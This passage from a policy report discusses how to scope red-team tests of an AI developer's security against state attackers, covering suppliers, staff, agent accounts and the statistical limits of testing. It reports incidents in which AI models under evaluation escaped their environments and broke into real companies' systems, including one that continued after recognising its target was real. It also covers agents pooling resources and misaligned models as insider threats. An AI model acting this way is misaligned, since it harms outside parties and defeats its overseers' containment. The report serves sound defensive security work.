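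Compartments also tend to have exceptions. A research director may need access to all eight, and so may the administrators who run the identity system. If ten of 400 people can read everything, an attacker would do well to target only those ten. At level 4, encryption should keep even a privileged user of one compartment out of the others, but somebody still has to decide who gets the keys. The SL5 draft relies partly on vetting and monitoring such people, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet them well enough without government help.

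At least up to level 3, there is a stronger case for dividing algorithmic secrets into compartments than for relying on a short list alone. Sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it has little downside and would have limited what a hacker could learn from a company-wide forum. The stricter measures make sense for a few secrets that would stay valuable for years, but would be wasted on techniques that rivals are likely to discover within months.

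Larkfield would still need a list of secrets, because somebody has to decide what goes into each compartment, but those secrets may change before the test ends. Preparation, intelligence work and the attack can together take more than nine months. A secret that the team picks at the start could appear in a published paper before testers look for it. The scope specification document should therefore name the compartments as the supporting systems and set flags at their boundaries, so that the flags remain useful when the secrets inside change.

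## Suppliers, people and AI agents that the scope can miss

All the flags so far are in systems that Larkfield runs or knowingly rents. But some of the people and machines that can reach its assets are other companies' staff and systems, and some have never appeared on any list, so Larkfield could defend every listed flag and still lose its best model.

### Suppliers with a login

A bank's scope document names the outside supplier of each listed system. This would cover Larkfield's two cloud hosts, but might not cover a company that only has a login to one of Larkfield's systems. For example, a data-labelling contractor's workers might use an unreleased model every day to rate its answers. The control team would list the model as Larkfield's own system and leave the supplier column empty.

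*Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported in April that Anthropic was investigating possible unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's environment. Anthropic had shared the model with only a small group of partners. According to *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), members of a private online forum reportedly gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. This may be the same incident as the API key theft described in Anthropic's August risk report.

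The best available guide to this kind of access covers outside evaluators, the firms and researchers who test models for developers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and consultations, involving 39 experts in all, for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank. Their Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access would contribute to each kind of harm. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

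| Evaluator's access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading outputs | Medium | Not rated | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals, including weights | High | Not rated | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | High |
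| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Low | Medium | Not rated |

Hurel and colleagues call infrastructure access the "hardest to detect and revoke". They don't rate read access that continues after the work ends, which is odd because a forgotten account that can still read weights would be among the worst things an evaluator could leave behind. They describe their ratings as indicative. Google, itself a developer, supported the project.

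The matrix doesn't cover cloud hosts, and Larkfield should not simply copy the infrastructure row for them. That row's medium rating for theft reflects the risk of an evaluator extracting information indirectly from the hardware. A cloud host has the machines in its own building, with decrypted weights in their memory, so "high" seems more appropriate.

Larkfield could still use the matrix to find gaps in its scope. The control team would list every outside party with any access, note the kind of access, and add any party rated high for theft or tampering to the scope. It should also consider how much damage a supplier with a minor role could do. Hurel and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which attackers stole login tokens from a chatbot supplier, Salesloft, and used them to take large amounts of data from companies that had connected the chatbot to their customer records. They also cite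 Meta's LLaMA model, which appeared in full on a public file-sharing network after Meta gave it to approved outside researchers in 2023.

Larkfield could run some checks without testers. For example, it could invent an evaluation firm, give it an account through the normal process, let its contract end, and see whether the login still works the next day. If it does, accounts from real evaluations that have ended are probably still open too.

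Attacking a supplier's own systems is harder, because testers need the supplier's permission. The European Commission bars testers from including out-of-scope systems without authorisation, and a cloud host with thousands of other customers has good reasons to refuse. EU rules partly solve this by letting financial firms that share a technology supplier run a pooled test, in which at least one scenario must include the supplier's relevant systems. AI developers could do the same with a shared cloud host or evaluation firm, though they would need to agree on who leads the test and keep their findings from one another.

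If the supplier still refuses, the control team could assume that an attacker has already broken into the supplier's systems. Testers would start with a supplier administrator's access and try to reach Larkfield's flags from there. The test would show how much Larkfield depends on the supplier's security, but not how good that security is.

### Evaluation environments

The scope of a threat-led test can miss evaluation environments, the supposedly isolated machines on which a developer or its contractor tests a model, because they often contain nothing worth stealing and the targets inside them are usually fictional. But in July 2026, two developers disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into the systems of real companies.

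OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) reports that the models that broke into Hugging Face also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and gained administrator access to a research cluster. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but OpenAI did not yet understand what this meant for containment when it resumed the evaluations in July. Its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI says the events did not affect customer data or its products.

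The disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations in all. The evaluation environment belonged to Irregular, an outside partner. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models had internet access, although Anthropic had told them they did not.

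In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the target was real but continued. In another incident, the newest of the three models involved stopped once it recognised that its target was real. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed nothing.

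These are the developers' own accounts. METR, an independent evaluation group, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have published a separate investigation of the alignment problems in OpenAI's case. When Anthropic published its account, it was discussing an outside review with METR.

Someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had only about a 4 percent chance of finding any of the six. A developer that relied on occasional spot checks would therefore probably miss incidents like these.

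A list of crown jewels would probably have missed the evaluation environment as well. Anthropic says its evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, so a control team that asked only what a thief could take would have given it a low priority. Because outsiders were harmed, the team should also ask what could get out of each system and whom it could hurt.

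Larkfield could turn this into a containment flag. Testers would start inside an evaluation environment and try to send a harmless signal to an outside server run by the control team. The signal would count only if it left by a route that existed before the test. The report should include how long anyone took to respond. Human testers can do this without running a dangerous model, but if they fail, a capable model might still succeed.

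The same flag should apply to environments that suppliers run. Before each evaluation, one named person at each company should confirm the network settings, since Anthropic and Irregular apparently both thought the environment was closed. Larkfield should not hire an evaluation supplier to test that supplier's own environment, even if the supplier also sells red teaming.

### What testers may do to staff

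Bank testers can deceive employees within limits. The ECB says a test may include email, telephone and in-person ruses, collecting staff passwords, and sending people into the firm under false identities. The firm needs a legal analysis first, because the law differs between countries. Contracts with testers should prohibit blackmail and threatening or bribing employees.

The testers' plan must also set ethical boundaries for deceiving staff. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) adds that it should explain how the testers will protect the privacy of the people involved. For Larkfield, these rules might work as follows:

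| Approach to staff | In a test | How to cover what testers cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive emails, calls and visits | Allowed within legal and ethical limits | No substitute needed |
| Paying an employee to help | Forbidden | Start a scenario with a cooperating employee |
| Blackmailing or threatening an employee | Forbidden | Start the same way, and check how the company handles reports of pressure |
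| Threatening an employee's family | Forbidden | Start the same way, and check what protection the company could offer |

The ECB's general ban on illegal and unethical actions would clearly cover threats to relatives, although the ECB doesn't list them separately. These limits are right, because an employer's security test doesn't justify making anyone fear for their family.

A hostile state might ignore all of these limits. It could offer an engineer more money than Larkfield pays, or threaten the engineer's relatives who live under its control. A recruited employee is valuable because they have a valid account, know where things are, and can explain unusual behaviour to colleagues. Most defences against outsiders would make no difference. If Larkfield distrusted everyone with family abroad, it would lose many good researchers and still miss those who sold secrets for money.

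The best substitute is to assume that the recruitment has already succeeded. The control team could lend testers an employee's account, but the testers would lack that employee's knowledge and relationships. A better option is to ask a trusted employee to join the control team and play the recruited insider. The employee would need written protection from discipline or arrest if security staff caught them. They should target only stand-ins.

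This scenario is especially useful for testing rules that require two people to approve an action. Thiergart and colleagues would require such approval for critical operations on protected models, with at least one participant from the most heavily vetted group. Suppose 20 people at Larkfield can copy weights, and a state has a 1 percent chance of recruiting each of them. The state then has about an 18 percent chance of recruiting at least one, but only a 1.7 percent chance of recruiting two or more.

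The second person may be much less of an obstacle than this calculation suggests. It assumes that each recruitment is independent, but the first recruit could help the state find another, or get an honest colleague to approve a request without reading it. To test this, the cooperating employee could ask an unsuspecting colleague to approve copying a stand-in file, giving a plausible but inadequate reason. If the colleague agrees, Larkfield should treat this as a fault in the approval process and not punish the colleague.

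None of this shows whether a state could recruit anyone. Testers should not make fake offers of money to find out, because that would come too close to the bribery the rules prohibit and could badly damage trust. Larkfield could instead have the cooperating employee report a made-up approach from a suspicious recruiter. The company would then learn whether the report reached someone who could help or sat unread in a shared mailbox. Employees under real pressure are more likely to come forward if earlier reports led to help rather than suspicion.

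### Accounts that belong to AI agents

Larkfield's AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, also have accounts. They write code, start experiments and use credentials to reach other systems. But the control team might overlook them, because they wouldn't be on a list of staff and a list of software might include only the program that starts them.

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned or compromised models "a distinct form of insider threat". A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. They leave specific measures to later revisions, partly because defences against states already overlap substantially with defences against such models. This is reasonable for access limits, since restricting what an account can read helps whether a spy, a thief or a model is using it. But their programme for human insiders also relies on interviews,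 references and restrictions on people who leave, which have no obvious equivalent for an agent.

Agent accounts belong in the scope because of what they can do, regardless of the agents' motives. Testers can find out what somebody could reach with an agent's permissions, but whether the agent would misuse them by itself is a question for evaluations of the model. OpenAI's July incident makes that question hard to dismiss, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

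The flags need little change. Testers would take over an agent's account, or receive one from the control team, and try to capture the same stand-ins they would pursue from an engineer's account. If the agent's account can reach a weight store and the engineer's cannot, Larkfield has probably, for convenience, given the agent too much access.

Larkfield might start thousands of agents a day, so it can't list each one. The control team could instead list groups of agents with the same permissions, such as those that can change training code and those that can only read documents. Each group should have a human owner who can explain why it needs its access and can suspend it. The test should also check whether defenders can suspend one group without stopping the others, because they may hesitate if their only option is to halt the company's research.

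If one agent writes a change to the training code and another copy of the same model approves it, the two may share blind spots, and an attacker who can fool one can probably fool both. A flag for signed code should therefore record whether a person took part in the approval. For weights, Thiergart and colleagues' requirement for a vetted custodian would prevent agents from approving one another's requests.

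A human tester using an agent's account can't closely imitate how agents behave. OpenAI found that agents assigned to separate tasks had pooled their discoveries and computing power. If testers capture a flag from an agent's account, Larkfield has given that account too much access, but many agents working together might still succeed where the testers fail.

### Systems nobody listed

Every list of functions, suppliers and accounts depends on what people remember to report. They forgot the research copy of the weights, and might also forget a trial account with a third cloud host or a server that came with a company Larkfield bought. A real attacker can still target an unlisted system, and may find it easier to enter because nobody maintains it.

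A data-flow inventory, which records where important data comes from and goes, can reveal some of these systems. The control team would follow the weights, training data and research code for a month and compare every destination with the scope specification document. This would miss a copy that nobody has moved in a year, so the team should also check records that other departments keep for their own purposes:

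| Record | What it might reveal |
|---|---|
| Cloud bills | Storage or machines that a project left running |
| Supplier invoices and contracts | Companies with access that no system owner reported |
| Accounts in the identity system | Logins for former staff, finished evaluations and retired agents |
| Outbound network logs | Transfers to places that are not on the list |

Bills are especially helpful, because somebody has to pay for a forgotten server even if nobody uses it. But they won't reveal a copy on a laptop or on a supplier's own machines.

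To cover the systems that remain hidden, testers could have an objective that names an asset but no system, such as showing that they can obtain Larkfield's best model from anywhere. This also tests whether the control team has chosen the right places for its other flags. If the testers ignore the listed stores and go for an old backup, the team learns that a thief might do the same.

The nearest precedent is the ECB's "Scenario X", in which bank testers can use methods that nobody has yet seen in a real attack. The ECB also wants testers to keep some freedom to improvise, but this freedom mainly concerns how they reach a target, since the attack scenarios still define the flags. An open-ended objective would also leave open where the target is.

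It would also conflict with the bank rules on flags and out-of-scope systems. Larkfield could address this with a "stop and ask" rule. Testers who found an unlisted system would record its location, leave its contents alone, and contact the control team, which would decide whether to add the system to the scope. A bank's control team and test managers can similarly approve new targets during a test.

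Testers who find model weights in a place the control team didn't know about will have more difficulty proving access than with an ordinary flag. The team couldn't have put a stand-in file there beforehand, and testers should not open the real weights to show that they could. Once testers report the location, the team could place a stand-in there with the same permissions as the real weights and let them continue. If the system belongs to a supplier or an employee, the team would need that party's consent first. Testers would have to wait for this. The new file might also alert the defenders, so the team should have an administrator who normally manages that system place it.

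The report should list these discoveries separately from captured flags. If the testers find no unlisted systems, the company should not conclude that there are none.

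## What a time-limited test leaves unknown about state attackers

If Larkfield's testers finish twelve weeks of attacks without reaching a flag, that is weak evidence that a hostile state could not have stolen the company's best model. A state could put in far more effort and use methods that the testers never tried.

### Three testers and a thousand attackers

The European Commission's regulation requires an external red team to have at least one manager with five or more years of experience in this kind of testing and two testers with two or more years each. Between them, they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. If all three worked full time for the minimum of twelve weeks, they would put in 36 person-weeks, or about 0.7 person-years.

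Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft with a very different attacker in mind, comparable to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They don't specify how many years, so the ratio depends on what one assumes:

| Length of the state operation | Compared with the minimum test | Compared with ten testers working for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,400 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
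| 2 years | 2,900 to 1 | 400 to 1 |
| 5 years | 7,200 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |

Test teams can be larger than the minimum, and the regulation requires a longer attack phase for a larger or more complex test. But even a long test with a large team would be tiny compared with a state attacker's effort.

This doesn't make a state 2,900 times as likely to succeed. A large operation probably spends much of its effort on work that testers can skip, such as hiding who is behind it. But a headcount also leaves out some of the state's advantages. Thiergart and colleagues also assume that the state has expertise years ahead of anything public and access built up over decades. For example, a state might have compromised one of Larkfield's suppliers before Larkfield existed.

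The gap matters most to a developer that wants to claim SL5. The attackers at SL3 are crime syndicates and disloyal insiders, whom a good commercial team can imitate fairly well.

### What testers may not do

Article 7 of the regulation forbids testers and intelligence providers to do any of the following:

- destroy equipment without authorisation
- change information or systems in an uncontrolled way
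- intentionally compromise the continuity of critical or important functions
- include out-of-scope systems without authorisation
- disclose test results without authorisation

Most of these bans allow agreed exceptions. For example, Larkfield could let testers wreck a spare server. The ban on compromising continuity allows none, and a developer should keep that ban. But a state that wanted to stop a rival's AI programme might destroy thousands of accelerators, and no test would show how well Larkfield could cope with that.

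After the test, testers must also remove their backdoors and malware, shut down the channels they used to control them, and securely delete the passwords and keys they captured. A state would leave its tools in place, so a test can't show whether an intruder could keep its access through two years of software updates and replaced servers.

The test could show whether the defenders can remove an intruder completely. The ECB recommends that testers ideally clean up only after replaying the attack with the defenders. Before the cleanup, Larkfield could ask its defenders to find everything the testers left behind, then compare their findings with the testers' list. If the defenders missed a backdoor, they might also miss one left by a state attacker.

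### Methods that need other evidence

Some state methods are so slow, specialised or intrusive that a threat-led test will rarely reproduce them. Larkfield would need to look for evidence elsewhere:

| Method | Why testers rarely use it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware altered before delivery | They would have to tamper with a manufacturer's or shipper's goods | Component inspection and laboratory tests |
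| A supplier compromised years in advance | They have neither the time nor the supplier's permission | Supplier reviews and design review |
| Electromagnetic leakage | They need special equipment and a suitable place to listen | Laboratory measurements |
| Stockpiled unknown vulnerabilities | They have few, and using one may reveal it | Design review, mathematical proofs about software, government-led tests |

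In bank tests, the ECB lets testers break into a building and plant a device if the firm formally consents and nobody breaks the law. Plugging a small computer into a meeting-room socket is a good test of the guards and the office network, but it doesn't test the risk from a chip altered in the factory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such a chip could bypass every other security mechanism.

They would have developers inspect critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. Developers would also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, for example to check that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

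Sampling is more likely to detect widespread tampering than a single implant. Suppose Larkfield buys 10,000 accelerators and inspects 100 of them with a method that never misses an implant. If an attacker altered 1 percent of the delivery, Larkfield would have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one altered accelerator. If the attacker altered only one accelerator, the chance would be 1 percent.

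Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the US government map the supply chains of AI hardware and software, including shipping routes where somebody could tamper with the goods. Such a map would show which suppliers Larkfield depends on most, but not whether a state had already compromised them. A design review can check how much damage a compromised supplier could do. For example, the SL5 draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on every network connection between sites. A reviewer can confirm from the plans that a flaw in one device would not expose the traffic.

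Electromagnetic leakage is easier to measure than to exploit. Electronic equipment gives off signals that can reveal the data it is processing. For the machines that run the most sensitive models, the draft calls for shielded racks that should weaken these signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. A laboratory can check that figure directly. If testers parked outside the building and picked up nothing, they might just have had a poor antenna, so the result wouldn't show that the shielding works.

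Unknown vulnerabilities are flaws that have no fix because the software's maker doesn't know about them. Design reviewers can examine what would still stop an attacker who could exploit such a flaw in, say, the identity system. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that software behaves as specified, although the proof covers only the properties in the specification.

Nevo also proposes that the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command lead quarterly exercises that attack strategically important AI systems with the methods states use, including unknown vulnerabilities, physical break-ins, insider credentials and techniques that commercial testers can't reproduce. These exercises would probably narrow the gap more than any commercial test. But the agencies might hold back their best tools, since using one on a closely monitored network could expose it. Other states may also have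 different tools. A developer with many foreign customers might hesitate to invite the CIA into its network.

### Interpreting an unreached flag

If a small commercial team captures a flag in twelve weeks, that is strong evidence of a weakness, because a state could presumably do the same, but the team's failure to reach a flag is much weaker evidence of security.

A simple calculation shows how weak. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and that no attempt affects another. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper bound, the highest success rate that the failures leave reasonably open:

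*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

If three scenarios fail, the true success rate could therefore still be as high as 63 percent. It may well be far lower, but three failures are too few to show that. With three scenarios per test and a test every three years, Larkfield would need about 60 years to collect 59 failures. Even at a 5 percent success rate, a patient attacker would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

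Real scenarios also break both assumptions. They are not identical, because the regulation requires the proposed scenarios to involve different attackers and methods. The 63 percent bound would then apply only to the average success rate of the three scenarios. Each scenario was attempted once, so its own bound is 95 percent.

The three scenarios are also not independent. The same testers may face the same identity system and defenders in all of them. If every scenario stops at the same login page, the result is closer to one failed attempt than to three. Defenders who catch the testers in the first scenario may also watch more closely during the second.

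A more basic problem is that a commercial team that follows Article 7 makes the attempts. Even 59 independent failures by such teams would not give an upper bound on the success rate of a state with an altered chip inside the cluster.

Larkfield could learn more by recording why the testers did not reach each flag:

| Reason | What Larkfield can conclude |
|---|---|
| A control blocked repeated attempts | The control resisted those methods |
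| Defenders noticed the testers and shut them out | Detection worked against that team, though a quieter one might have escaped notice |
| Time ran out while the testers were still advancing | An attacker with more time might well reach the flag |
| The rules forbade the next step | Nothing about that step |
| Nobody tried | Nothing |

A slow transfer of weights that the testers could not finish belongs in the third row. If the report listed every flag only as "not captured", directors could not tell whether a control had stopped the attack or nobody had tried it.

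### Starting inside the network

Threat-led testing can partly address this problem by using leg-ups to replace the slowest part of an attack. A state might spend two years breaking into a supplier, whereas Larkfield's control team can give testers that supplier's account immediately. The ECB says that any information given to the intelligence provider should be something an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and no legal or ethical limits. The same standard is sensible for access given to testers.

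If defenders catch the testers and the test can't otherwise continue, the regulation allows the two sides to work together as a last resort. One way is "catch-and-release", in which the defenders detect the testers and then let them resume. After the attack phase, the control team must also hold a joint exercise, called purple teaming, which can cover what the testers could not test. The exercise can be theoretical or practical, according to the ECB's purple-teaming guidance (2025). Larkfield could use it to work through an attack in which a state had poisoned training data months before anyone noticed.

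These methods make the later defences testable, but they don't show how likely a state is to get the access that the testers were given. The ECB also says that leg-ups should not disable security controls or give testers direct access to the flags, because reaching a flag would then prove very little. But a real attacker might use an altered chip or an unknown vulnerability to disable a control. A leg-up can therefore imitate a state's position in the network more easily than its ability to disable controls. Larkfield could test some of this during the joint exercise by switching off a control on an isolated copy of the system and seeing whether the next one holds.

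A test also has no pass or fail result. The ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?* repeats this principle, and its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) likewise gives learning as the aim. The test's designers never promised to prove that a firm is safe from states, so it would be unfair to criticise the test for failing to do so.

This is a complete answer if Larkfield only wants to find and fix weaknesses, but it is less satisfying if the company has to make a yes-or-no decision. For instance, a developer about to train a model that calls for SL4 needs to know whether it has reached that level, and learning a lot from the test won't settle that. Directors and customers may also treat a test in which no flags were captured as a pass, however the ECB describes it.

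Larkfield could reduce that risk by reporting only that testers who started with a supplier's account failed to reach the weights in twelve weeks. That finding is useful, and much narrower than a claim that Larkfield can resist state attackers.

### AI agents on the testing team

The comparison in person-years assumes that people do all the work, but AI agents can now do much of it. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, built a group of specialised agents that work through the stages of a penetration test and share what they find. According to CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, the agents used publicly available models and consistently found exploitable vulnerabilities in production-grade applications.

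CERT-EU also describes how quickly these abilities have improved. The best agents' success rate on a benchmark of critical vulnerabilities from real software rose from 13 to 90 percent in less than a year. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview produced working attacks on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine 181 times in several hundred attempts, while an earlier model did so twice.

Those figures date from the spring of 2026 or earlier, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. That break-in was a complete intrusion against a real company, which is closer to the work of a threat-led team than a benchmark is.

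With agents, three testers could try far more routes in twelve weeks. Agents also help with some of the state methods that tests usually leave out, most of all with finding unknown vulnerabilities. CERT-EU reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some in decades-old code. A commercial team with a similar model could search Larkfield's software for unknown vulnerabilities. Agents would help much less with altering a chip at a factory or spending years gaining a supplier's trust.

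Agents also may not narrow the gap in resources. If they made each tester ten times as productive, the minimum test would equal about 7 person-years of work, and a two-year state operation would still be nearly 300 times as large. But the state can use agents too, and if they help both sides equally, the ratio stays at 2,900 to 1.

Agents do not solve the statistical problem either. They could make 59 attempts in an afternoon, but copies of the same model are likely to miss the same weaknesses, so 59 failures might amount to only a few independent ones.

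People would also have to check the results, because models can invent vulnerabilities or misjudge how serious they are. If agents reported 1,000 possible flaws and each took two hours to check, the work would take 2,000 hours, but the minimum team has only 1,440 hours in twelve 40-hour weeks. Testers could ignore most of these reports during the attack, since they need only one route that works, but Larkfield would then have a long list of unchecked reports. A covert team also can't run its agents at full speed, because thousands of attempts would probably set off alarms.

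Agents might also go outside the agreed scope, which Article 7 forbids. After the July incident, a written instruction to stay in scope seems inadequate. Larkfield should block out-of-scope systems at the network level and, as CERT-EU recommends, have a person approve any exploitation. It should also ask whose model the testers are using. If a rival developer serves that model, the testers could send the rival a detailed description of Larkfield's weaknesses.

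### Assurance beyond one test

A developer that wants to make broader claims needs evidence about the whole company over a longer period. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine a developer's digital systems, computing hardware and governance together. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident auditors can be in their conclusions. The levels don't measure how good the security is, so an audit could give high assurance that a company's security is poor.

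| Level | Duration | What auditors examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One system, with limited internal information | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | One or more systems, internal records and staff interviews | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
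| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | Compromised hardware supply chains; extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The whole company, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. Some of them work for organisations that already assess AI systems and could gain business from the proposal.

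Even at AAL-3, auditors with years of access to everything could miss an altered chip. AAL-4 adds destructive tests of hardware samples, but sampling can still miss a single implant.

The upper levels are mainly designed to catch a company that deceives its auditors. Larkfield could be honest and still have a foreign intelligence service in its network, so an audit would not replace a threat-led test. The audit could supply evidence the test lacks, for example on whether anyone carried out the hardware inspections or fixed the weaknesses found in the previous test. But auditors with full access to every model would become a target themselves. Brundage and colleagues suggest having them work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, and dividing the most sensitive material among them.

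They also want auditors to check each part of a company as often as it changes. Governance might need a thorough review once or twice a year, a major release would trigger its own review, and software would monitor fast-changing settings continuously. An audit conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed.

Larkfield could apply the same rule to its threat-led test. The report would name the models, storage sites and cloud hosts that the test covered. If Larkfield copied its weights to a third cloud a month later, the result would not cover that copy, and the next full test might be almost three years away. The company could run a smaller test of the new host before sending any weights there.
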